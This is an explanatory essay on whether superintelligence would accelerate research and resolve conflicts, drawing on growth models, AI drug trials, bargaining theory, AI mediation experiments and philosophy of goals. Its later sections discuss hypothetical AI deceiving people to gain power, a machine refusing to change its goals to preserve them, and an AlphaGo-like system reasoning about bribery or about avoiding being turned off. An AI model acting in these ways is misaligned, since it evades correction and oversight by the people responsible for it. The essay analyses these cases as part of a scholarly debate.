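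Amodei's tenfold speed-up is therefore possible in this model, but only if AI takes over about 80% of what human researchers do and machines become about ten times as productive. Amodei would probably accept those conditions. He describes AI as a virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do, including directing laboratory robots, and he warns against thinking of it as a tool for analysing data. The two disagree less about how bottlenecks work than about how many tasks AI could take over.

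That number will differ between fields. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligence to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, and the proofs of 2026 fit that expectation. He thinks the gain could be modest in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

### How far to trust the numbers

The ceiling depends heavily on θ. With s still at a third and no human tasks handed over, infinite intelligence makes progress 3.4 times as fast if θ is −½, but only 1.5 times as fast under the strictest bottleneck, where the weakest task determines the overall pace.

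Jones and a colleague had earlier estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found it below zero in all of them, typically about −1. But they did this by comparing research teams made up of different people, and how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one may be a poor guide to how well computing makes up for a shortage of experiments. Jones thinks the same principle applies. He points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists have not come to understand the economy thousands of times faster. He also notes that AlphaFold enormously improved one step in drug design but has not by itself made the whole process much faster.

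The model also leaves out the effect Anissimov thought mattered most. In its basic calculation, better AI doesn't raise the productivity of tasks it doesn't perform. But if good planning let a laboratory learn as much from one experiment as it used to learn from three, its experiments would be three times as productive, even though the cells grew no faster. The model could be extended to include this effect, but the answer would depend on how much planning improves experiments, which nobody has measured.

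Other omissions point towards slower progress. The calculations cover only the initial speed-up, which would fade if each discovery made the next one harder. There may also be more bottlenecks outside the laboratory. Benjamin Jones notes that people depend on many organs, so even if every cancer were cured, they would still die of heart disease or dementia. A large increase in lifespan would require fast progress against nearly all the major diseases.

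Even a small increase in the growth rate compounds over time. A factor of 1.44 would raise annual growth in output per unit of input from 1.8% to about 2.6%. After 150 years, people would be roughly 50 times as rich instead of 15 times.

### Intelligence and the physical economy

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical part, P, and an intelligence part, I, which covers everything people could do remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take. Better control of an excavator wastes less of its effort, but even perfect control can't make the shovel hold more earth. If we write their formula with the symbol θ again, output is

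[τP^θ + (1 − τ)I^θ]^(1/θ)

where τ (tau) is the weight of the physical part. If θ is below zero, I^θ shrinks towards nothing as intelligence grows, and output levels off at an amount that depends only on P. They call this intelligence saturation. In their baseline θ is about −0.67. Suppose the intelligence part earned half of all income to begin with. Infinite intelligence would then raise output about 2.8 times and no further, if physical production stayed the same.

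The two models reach a ceiling for the same two reasons. First, their inputs are complements, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and any value below 1 produces a ceiling. Benjamin Jones's typical θ corresponds to 0.5, and Kording and Marinescu use 0.6. Second, the scarce input does not grow when intelligence does.

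Neither assumption has strong support at the scale of a superintelligence. Kording and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured how well intelligence replaces physical inputs. They took the figure of 0.6 from studies of how American manufacturers substitute between machinery and workers. Those studies cover ordinary changes in wages and prices, and a formula that fits such changes may fail when one input grows a millionfold. Kording and Marinescu's best evidence is that computing power doubled about every two years for decades, yet information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth. They also cite a Danish study in which chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time, but that is weak evidence about systems far more capable than early chatbots.

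A superintelligence could also raise the ceiling by designing cheap robots that build more robots, which would increase the physical input, P. Kording and Marinescu reply that hardware improves slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, a far slower fall than in the cost of AI work. But human engineers set that pace, and a superintelligence might improve robots faster. The ceiling is therefore more convincing as a forecast for the first few years after a superintelligence appears than as a permanent limit.

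### Problems that more computing barely helps

Some problems could remain hard for a superintelligence even when they require no experiments. Suppose a planner wants the best combination of projects from a list, and the only sure method is to check every combination. Each extra project doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more projects in the same time, because doubling 20 times multiplies the work by about a million. A superintelligence could do much better only by finding a faster method, and if P and NP differ, some problems have no fast method.

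Small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster.

These limits often matter little in practice, as with the delivery company's routes. Protein folding is another example. In the 1990s computer scientists proved that, in simplified models of folding, finding the best shape for any possible chain is in this hard class of problems. AlphaFold succeeds anyway because it deals mostly with natural proteins, and evolution has favoured chains that fold reliably. Similarly, a city can build drains large enough for any likely storm without knowing the date of next year's worst one. Hardness and chaos matter most when only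 an exact answer or a long forecast will do.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has sped up some parts of drug development but not others. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, on which the agency expects to decide in early 2027. In *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026), its maker Takeda reported that 36.5% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking a rival pill.

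It is less clear how much AI contributed. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and the protein the drug blocks was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research has said he would not call zasocitinib the first AI drug.

Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company went from target to candidate drug in 18 months, when older methods would have taken three to four years. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. The first patient in the final-stage trial took the drug in September 2026. That trial will treat about 320 people for a year each, and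 its main results are due in October 2029.

So AI saved about two years at the start, and the developer must now wait three years for one trial. Developing a drug can take up to 15 years (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*), so two years is a useful saving but a small part of the total. Biology doesn't account for all of the remaining time, since each patient in the rentosertib trial needs only one year of treatment. Much of the rest of the wait is presumably spent finding patients, and using more hospitals could shorten it.

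AI may help more by choosing better drugs than by finding them sooner. Regulators approve only about 12% of the candidates that companies develop, a rate that has barely changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. If the rate rose to 24%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, though no trial would run any faster. In an early sign of improvement, 45% of drugs from small companies built around AI advance from the second stage of trials, against 29% across the industry, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*. The 45% figure rests on few drugs, and the companies may have chosen easier targets. Some drugs identified with AI have also failed, including Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, which never got past an early trial.

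Some companies now simulate whole trials, sometimes in a month or less. One of them, BioinvestGPT, gave reporters its predictions for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine, so the record is promising but too short to rely on.

Amodei argues that trials take so long largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in about nine months. A drug against ageing would be much harder to test, because the result takes decades to appear. Amodei hopes for a biological marker, perhaps something in the blood, that would show early whether such a drug was working. Proving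 that a marker predicts how people age would normally take decades of follow-up, but researchers already have stored blood from people whose later lives they recorded, and an AI might find the marker there. Researchers would still have to show that a drug which improves the marker also makes people live longer.

The drugs now in late trials also provide little evidence about the newest AI. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, so when the agency decides on it in 2027, the methods behind it will be seven years old. If drugs designed with the models of late 2026 take as long, the agency will decide on them in about 2033.

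## Which problems last because people's interests conflict?

Some problems last even when solving them requires no further experiments. Fukuyama argues that many cities lack clean water because too many people would lose something if the supply were improved. Residents don't want to pay higher charges. Unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up for new pipes. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. Many poor countries also have "water mafias", armed gangs that buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who tries to stop them.

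He writes that such a city lacks an implementation plan. A superintelligence might well supply one. Workers could get pensions, shops could be compensated, and crews could dig at night. If clean water is worth more to the city than it costs everyone put together, some set of payments would leave nearly everybody better off. So the puzzle is why people so often fail to agree on the payments, or don't trust each other to make them.

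### Everyone understands and nobody pays

Economists study part of this puzzle with a public goods game. Four players start with 10 coins each and may put any number into a common pot. For every coin in the pot, each player receives 0.4 of a coin, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes everything, the pot holds 40 coins and each player ends up with 16. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.

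However, a player who puts in a coin gets only 0.4 of it back, losing 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end up with 12 each and the fourth with 22. Each player does best by giving nothing, whatever the others do, even though all four would be better off if everyone contributed than if no one did. Situations like this are called collective action problems.

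The players already understand the game, so explaining it to them changes nothing. If a superintelligence advised one player on how to finish with the most coins, it would recommend keeping their own. If it advised all four separately, it would give each the same advice, and they would finish with 10 coins each.

Real people do somewhat better than that. In laboratory versions, they usually contribute about half of what they have at first and less in later rounds. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported in 2000 that contributions rose when players could pay to fine one another. A fine of more than 0.6 coins for each coin held back makes contributing the better choice even for a selfish player. A clever adviser could calculate the right fine, but someone would still need the authority to collect it.

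Cleaning up a river is a better example of such a good than the piped water it supplies, since a utility can cut off a household that doesn't pay. Everybody downstream benefits from the cleanup, and each factory would rather the others paid for it.

### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

War is a harder test, because the parties lose so much by failing to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two states that both reason well would ever fight. Suppose they dispute something worth 100, and the winner of a war would take all of it. State A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to fighting, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. So both sides prefer any split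 that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

More generally, suppose A wins with probability p and fighting causes losses of a for A and b for B, measured as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − a and p + b. The width of that range is the two sides' total losses, so some acceptable deal exists whenever war causes any loss. This result assumes that the two sides can divide the prize finely and that their leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake. So conflicting interests alone don't explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from finding the deal or keeping it.

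**Private information.** Each state knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other doesn't. If both sides think they have an 80% chance of winning, each wants at least 70 of the 100, and no split can satisfy them. They could tell each other what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A weak state, for example, gains by claiming to be strong. On 21 July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave the warning little weight, because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight.

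Sometimes a state can't prove its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance if it struck at once. Fearon notes that Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply claimed to be strong, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

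A state may risk war deliberately. Suppose A can't tell whether fighting would cost B 10 or 30. B will accept a demand for 70 in either case, but will accept a demand for 90 only if its cost is 30. Otherwise B will fight, and A's expected payoff from war is 50. Once A thinks B's cost is more likely to be 30 than 10, demanding 90 has the higher expected payoff, even though the chance of war may be almost 50%. A more intelligent leader with the same information would make the same demand.

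A superintelligence would remove some of this danger. Analysts with the same facts often make different forecasts because wars are complicated, and better reasoning should narrow those differences. A superintelligence might also work out an enemy's secrets from satellite pictures and shipping records. But the enemy could also use one to hide those secrets and bluff more convincingly, and it is hard to predict which side would gain more. A machine that both states trusted could look at all their secrets and announce only the odds, but each state would still have a motive to give it false figures.

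A **commitment problem** arises when an agreement would benefit both sides but fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a shoot-out, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to keep the peace.

His most important case is a state that is growing stronger. Suppose A and B divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and a war now would settle both years. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war now, but a 90% chance next year. If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, which is 130. Both would do better by agreeing to give B 70 each year, since B would get 140 and A would get 60, compared with 50 from war. But next year B could expect to gain nothing from a war, because a 10% chance of winning 100 would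 only make up for the 10 it loses by fighting. A will then be able to take everything, and B knows this. The most A can offer now is all of this year's 100, which is less than 130, so B attacks.

Neither state has misunderstood the situation. B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A. Greater intelligence alone would therefore not remove the problem, and a clearer view of A's future strength might make B attack sooner. Intelligence could help indirectly by finding a way to change the situation. For instance, A might hand over some of the territory that is making it stronger, or engineers might invent defences that make attacking pointless. But they might equally invent weapons that reward whoever strikes first. A LessWrong post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies the model to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as states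 compete to build it. A country about to build a superintelligence would be an extreme case of a state growing stronger.

**Indivisible stakes.** Two princes can't both be king of Spain. Fearon accepts that indivisible stakes could in principle cause a war but doubts that they often do, because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. The parties can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. In the original example, a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the whole prize would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because if B lost the draw it would have nothing, and it could still expect 30 from fighting. A superintelligence could easily design a fair lottery, but the lottery would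 prevent war only if the loser accepted the result.

Fearon treats each state as a single actor and leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, though he thinks such cases are very important. Similarly, the gangs that sell water profit from an arrangement that makes the city as a whole poorer.

Commitment problems also explain why it can be hard to buy off the water workers. The mayor could promise them pensions in return for accepting automation. The workers can shut off the water by striking now, but they will have much less power once machines run the pumps. If they expect the next mayor to cut the pensions, they have good reason to refuse even a generous offer, however well the plan is designed.

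### When people disagree about what counts as better

Most of the people in Fukuyama's city want things like money, jobs and convenience, and they disagree about who should get them. Other disputes are about what a good outcome would be. A rough way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether a payment could settle the dispute. A shopkeeper may accept a few thousand dollars for a month of lost trade. Someone who believes that a river is sacred may be insulted by an offer of compensation for damming it.

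In the early 2000s, Americans argued about who should receive donated kidneys. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the existing system took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain. Critics asked whether it treated older people unfairly and ignored how urgent each case was. After many rounds of public consultation over 20 years, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patients' groups widely praised it. A superintelligence could have quickly predicted the effects of every proposed formula, which might have saved some of those years. But predictions can't determine how many extra years of life for a young patient would justify making an older one wait.

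The design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber called problems like this "wicked" in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). A "tame" problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, is one that people can state exactly and know when they have solved. With a wicked problem, people can't agree on what the problem is. Someone who blames poverty on low wages already leans toward a different remedy from someone who blames it on poor schooling. Planners never reach a point where the problem is clearly solved, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Their solutions are better or worse rather than true or false, and people judge them by different values. Planners also can't experiment freely, because every serious attempt changes people's lives.

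Wicked problems are hard both because they are complex and because people want different outcomes. A superintelligence should help greatly with the complexity, for example by tracing how a change in housing policy would affect schools, traffic and wages. It could also show when a disagreement rests on a factual mistake. But better forecasts won't settle a disagreement between people who accept the same facts and still rank the outcomes differently. If reasoning can answer moral questions, which Bostrom accepts is possible, a superintelligence might find the answers, but it would then have to convince people who started with other values.

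A problem can be tame in one place and wicked in another. Rittel and Webber counted piped water among the problems American professionals had already solved.

### Could abundance shrink the stakes?

Cheap production can ease disputes over money, and it can also bring self-interest into line with the common good. In the game with four players, a contributor gets back only 0.4 of each coin. If better technology raised that figure to 1.1, selfish players would contribute everything, and nobody would need to persuade or fine them. Similarly, solar panels have become cheaper than burning coal in many places, so people buy them to save money and also reduce pollution. Abundance would also make it easier to compensate people who lose out. A city that had become three times as rich could probably pay every displaced water worker a full wage for life with a small share of its income.

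Wealth doesn't always make agreement easier, though. In Fearon's model, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war depends on the cost of war relative to the prize. If the prize rises from 100 to 1,000 and each side's cost stays at 10, that range shrinks from a fifth of the prize to a fiftieth. So abundance should ease a dispute over farmland if food becomes so cheap that neither side needs the land, but it could worsen a dispute over who controls the machines that produce the abundance. Technology also can't multiply some things, like the presidency or first place in a ranking.

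This reply depends on intelligence and on the energy and materials needed to use it. Fukuyama doubts the planet can supply energy and materials on that scale.

### Could AI agents make bargaining and checking cheap?

Many worthwhile deals fail because negotiating them would take too long. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if people could bargain at no cost over clearly defined rights, they would reach an efficient arrangement no matter who held the rights at first. A water authority that needs to close streets for work can't negotiate separately with 5,000 shopkeepers, so it offers them all the same terms. If each shopkeeper had an AI agent, the agents might agree on individual terms in an afternoon. A bakery's street could be closed in the evenings and a toy shop's in January, with a different payment for each.

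*Habermolt* (2026) applies a similar idea to public debate. AI mediators can already combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

An agent that serves a shopkeeper well will exaggerate the shopkeeper's losses whenever that would get a better deal. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this incentive limits what bargaining can achieve. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what something is worth to them, and either might value it more. Then no voluntary procedure can guarantee that they make every worthwhile trade unless an outsider contributes money. The obstacle is the incentive to misreport, so it would remain however intelligent the negotiators were. Faster bargaining could still make possible many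 deals that now fail only because they take too much time.

AI could also check whether people keep their promises, by reading water meters, company accounts or satellite pictures of missile bases. Checking helps most when the injured party can still respond. If the four players meet repeatedly and can see at once who has held back, they can stop contributing too, and the fear of that may keep everyone contributing. Checking helps much less against a state that has grown too strong to resist, as in the two-year example, where B would see A break the agreement but could do nothing about it.

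Better bargaining and better checking both work by adding intelligence and information, though an inspector also needs permission to enter the missile base. People with bad aims can use that intelligence and information too. Gangs that sell water could use AI agents to fix their prices and spot any member who undercut the rest. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, expect advanced AI to amplify human power and contradictions along with human intelligence. They also argue that slow institutions have so far given societies time to live with inconsistent values, and that AI would take this time away. They support this with theory rather than measurements, but it is a fair warning against assuming that only peacemakers would get better tools.

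### The Habermas Machine and other AI mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five, and discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each participant privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and kept the winning statement. In the full procedure, participants ranked several winning drafts, criticised the top one, and then ranked versions revised in response to their criticisms.

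In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, though participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's, so a group split four to one scored 60 points. After groups used the machine, their scores rose by about eight points on average. Scores didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Groups also moved closer together when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the method may matter more than the machine. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, but their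 views received a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, so the machine didn't simply side with the majority.

The researchers then ran a citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across groups. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

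These results show that people's views are often closer than they seem, and that AI can find the overlap within seconds. The system was built on an old model, so a current one might well do better. But nobody in the experiment had to give anything up. Agreeing to a paragraph about taxes doesn't commit anyone to paying more each month, as agreeing to a higher water bill would. Participants also had little reason to exaggerate, as they might if the winning statement became law. The Habermas Machine mainly produces consensus, a statement that everyone can accept. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) distinguishes this from compromise, in which each side makes concessions.

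Some critics object to making agreement the goal at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted people to steer debate towards consensus. Other researchers are trying to protect minorities better. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for a voting rule that would guarantee them influence in every discussion, not only on average.

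Two newer experiments suggest that much depends on whether people want the same thing. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some facts that the others lacked, and everyone earned a bonus if the group chose correctly. In some groups, an AI that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued against early favourites. Of these groups, 56.5% chose correctly, compared with 32.6% of groups that had no help.

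In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), each of 164 participants played an online seller whose interests conflicted with those of a buyer, played by an AI. They quarreled over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. The AI mediator calmed the sellers and suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for untrained human mediators. Yet someone walked away from 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, compared with 54% without a mediator and 58% with a human one. Those differences could easily be chance, because each group had only 50 to 59 disputes.

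The mediators could see what each side had said it wanted most, so the usual secrecy was not the main obstacle. Sellers also lost their bonus when talks failed. Many of the failures therefore look more like the result of anger or pride than of people soundly weighing their interests. The two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show exactly how much a conflict of interest reduces the benefit of AI, but the contrast is what the theory predicts.

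There is less evidence from real conflicts. In *Using collective dialogues and AI to find common ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) worked with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. With AI's help, the peacebuilders produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of participants on each side supported. That is impressive in wartime, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP) is now running a much harder test in its *AI Pulse* project, which holds dialogues and polls with representative samples of both publics.

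General chatbots were poor advisers on such conflicts in 2025. The Institute for Integrated Transitions asked six leading models about Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Its *Innovations in peace negotiations and conflict resolution* reports that the models gave dangerous advice without the basic checks that any human mediator would make. Newer models may be better.

A mediator adds intelligence to a negotiation. It can find a deal the parties have missed and describe it in words they can accept, but it can't make them keep the deal.

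### Who enforces the agreement?

A sheriff would solve the gunslingers' problem without making either of them cleverer. A machine that reliably detected and punished every broken promise could do the same for states. B could trust A's promise to give B 70 next year, the loser of a lottery would hand over the prize, and everyone would contribute in the public goods game. This is the optimists' most complete answer to commitment problems, but it depends on people obeying the machine or being unable to resist it, however intelligent it is. Even a simple machine could enforce many agreements if it had enough force behind it.

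In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) warns against defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, because that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. Physicists don't run the world, and Richard Trevithick died poor after inventing the high-pressure steam engine, though having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to win through ordinary competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

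A reader replied that thousands of copies of one AI could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people, and work together towards the same goals. This objection is serious because people differ only modestly in intelligence, so the weak link between intelligence and political office among them is little evidence about a mind far beyond the human range. In Trevithick's Britain, intelligence also produced power for a whole society, and a large population of AI copies would resemble a society more than a lone inventor. A superintelligence might earn money, win trust or deceive people until it had the power Bostrom expects. It could then enforce agreements, but through that power rather than intelligence alone.

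If people instead chose to give a machine this authority, they would first have to solve another commitment problem. A state that expects to be stronger next year has little reason to accept an enforcer that would hold it to this year's terms. Weaker states would want proof that the machine didn't secretly serve its builders. AI might help them inspect it, but all the states would have to agree to the enforcer before any of them grew strong enough to refuse.

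A single city has an easier task because it already has a government and police. But they may be too weak to confront the gangs that sell water, or may be taking bribes from those gangs. A superintelligence could trace the payments and name the officers who took them. If judges were taking bribes too, the city would probably need a national government willing to send its own police.

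## Does greater intelligence change what one wants?

Models of bargaining and war treat people's aims as fixed. The rising state wants territory, the factory's owner wants to avoid paying for a clean river, and the gang wants a high price for its water. If greater intelligence improved people's aims as well as their plans, it might make such conflicts fade. A superintelligence might even want good things without being trained to.

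Intelligence changes some wants. A driver who learns that a bridge has collapsed stops wanting to reach it, because she wanted it only as a way home. Philosophers call this kind of want an instrumental goal, and something wanted for its own sake a final goal. They disagree about whether a more intelligent mind would tend to have better final goals.

### Wrongdoing as a mistake

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. Most people think a man can know another drink is bad for him and take it anyway, because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates assumes, for the sake of argument, that "good" means pleasant and "bad" means painful. On that assumption, the popular explanation is that the man knowingly chose the worse option because something good overcame him, which Socrates finds absurd.

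Socrates thinks a man who takes a drink he will regret has made a mistake of measurement. Pleasures and pains close at hand look larger than distant ones, as nearby objects do. Suppose the drink will bring 5 units of pleasure tonight and 8 units of pain tomorrow. If tomorrow's pain looks like only 3 units tonight, he will drink. Socrates concludes that an art of measurement would save him from this mistake.

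If Socrates is right, a superintelligence could greatly improve human conduct simply by showing people how good or bad the consequences of their choices will be. But many drinkers accurately predict tomorrow's hangover and still pour another glass. The argument also covers only mistakes about one's own good. A gang leader who profits from selling water may have calculated his own gain perfectly. To show that he is mistaken too, Socrates needs the further claim, which he defends in the *Gorgias*, that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it.

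### Singer's escalator and Pinker's moral Flynn effect

The philosopher Peter Singer argues that reasoning can widen people's concern for others. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares it to an escalator, because people who step on may end up somewhere they didn't intend. A hunter who wants the largest share of the meat won't persuade the others by saying "Because I'm me," so he says that he killed the animal. That reason would entitle anyone else who made a kill to the same share, so he has committed himself to a rule. Somebody may then ask why the rule should apply only within the tribe. If nobody can name a difference that matters, people who want to be consistent have reason to extend their concern to other tribes, then to all of humanity and, in Singer's view, to animals.

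Opponents of slavery used arguments like this one, but defenders of slavery escaped the inconsistency by inventing differences between the races. This fits the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend verdicts they have already reached. A person can also become consistent by giving up any claim to be fair.

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a "moral Flynn effect", in which people who had become better at abstract thought also became better at imagining themselves in another person's position, and this helped to reduce violence.

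The timing only partly fits. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, long before anyone could measure a rise in test scores, and scores were already rising in the decades of the two world wars. Schooling, wealth and trade also grew over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much of the decline in violence came from better reasoning. Pinker also cites studies in which more intelligent people cooperate more, but those studies compare people within the ordinary human range of intelligence.

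Pinker's claim that reason makes people peaceful applies to reasoners who care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and can follow their arguments. Singer's hunter is in that position, since he has to justify himself to people whose help he needs. A superintelligence that nobody could harm, and that needed nobody's help, might never have a reason to start justifying itself to others.

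### Cleverness and the passions

Aristotle thought good aims came from character rather than intellect, and that people acquire character largely through upbringing and habit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes cleverness as the ability to find and take the steps that lead to an aim. He praises it when the aim is good and calls it villainy when the aim is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and good character. On this view, greater intelligence would make a gang leader better at extortion and help a decent mayor do more good.

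Aristotle also discusses people who know better and act badly anyway. He compares them to a drunk reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. The drunk can say the words, but the knowledge doesn't affect him at that moment.

David Hume went further in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason has two functions, working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and discovering what causes what. Neither moves people to act unless they already care about the result. A merchant, for example, adds up what he owes because he wants to pay his debts. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", and said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

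But Hume allowed that reason can change many wants indirectly. Someone who wants a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop wanting it when they learn that it tastes foul. A mayor who opposes new pipes only because he thinks they would bankrupt the city should drop his opposition once he sees correct figures. Many harmful policies rest partly on factual errors, so a superintelligence could remove a good deal of conflict even if Hume was right, though it could not argue the gang leader out of wanting to be rich.

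Hume's opponents reply that people sometimes come to care about something new after thinking hard about it. For example, a meat-eater reads about factory farms and becomes a vegetarian. Hume could say that the reader already disliked cruelty and only learned that the farms were cruel. Almost any change of heart fits both descriptions, so it is hard to think of an observation that would settle which is correct.

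### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom applies a similar idea to artificial minds. In his orthogonality thesis, he claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

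The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. Its design might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human belief and desire.

Bostrom also argues that intelligent agents will usually protect their goals. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it expects to make a billion if it keeps that goal but only ten if it switches to caring about clean water. It judges the switch by its current goal, so it refuses. Bostrom made the same point in 2003 with the example of a true friend, who doesn't want to become somebody who would hurt you. He thought the argument might not apply to people, because they have many competing drives and often no clear top goal. Even a machine might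 change its goals in some circumstances, for example to win the trust of trading partners who could inspect those goals.

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. Writers who warn of an unstoppable superintelligence mean general intelligence, like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. They compare the two to a general and a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to follow an order, while the general keeps asking which problem matters now and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

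Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. To be dangerous, the machine would have to think about much more than the game. It might realise, for instance, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why a machine capable of these thoughts could never think that an honest win is more honourable than a bribe, or that some things matter more than Go. People brought up with a bizarre goal can reflect on it and give it up, and Müller and Cannon expect a mind with greater general intelligence to be able to do the same.

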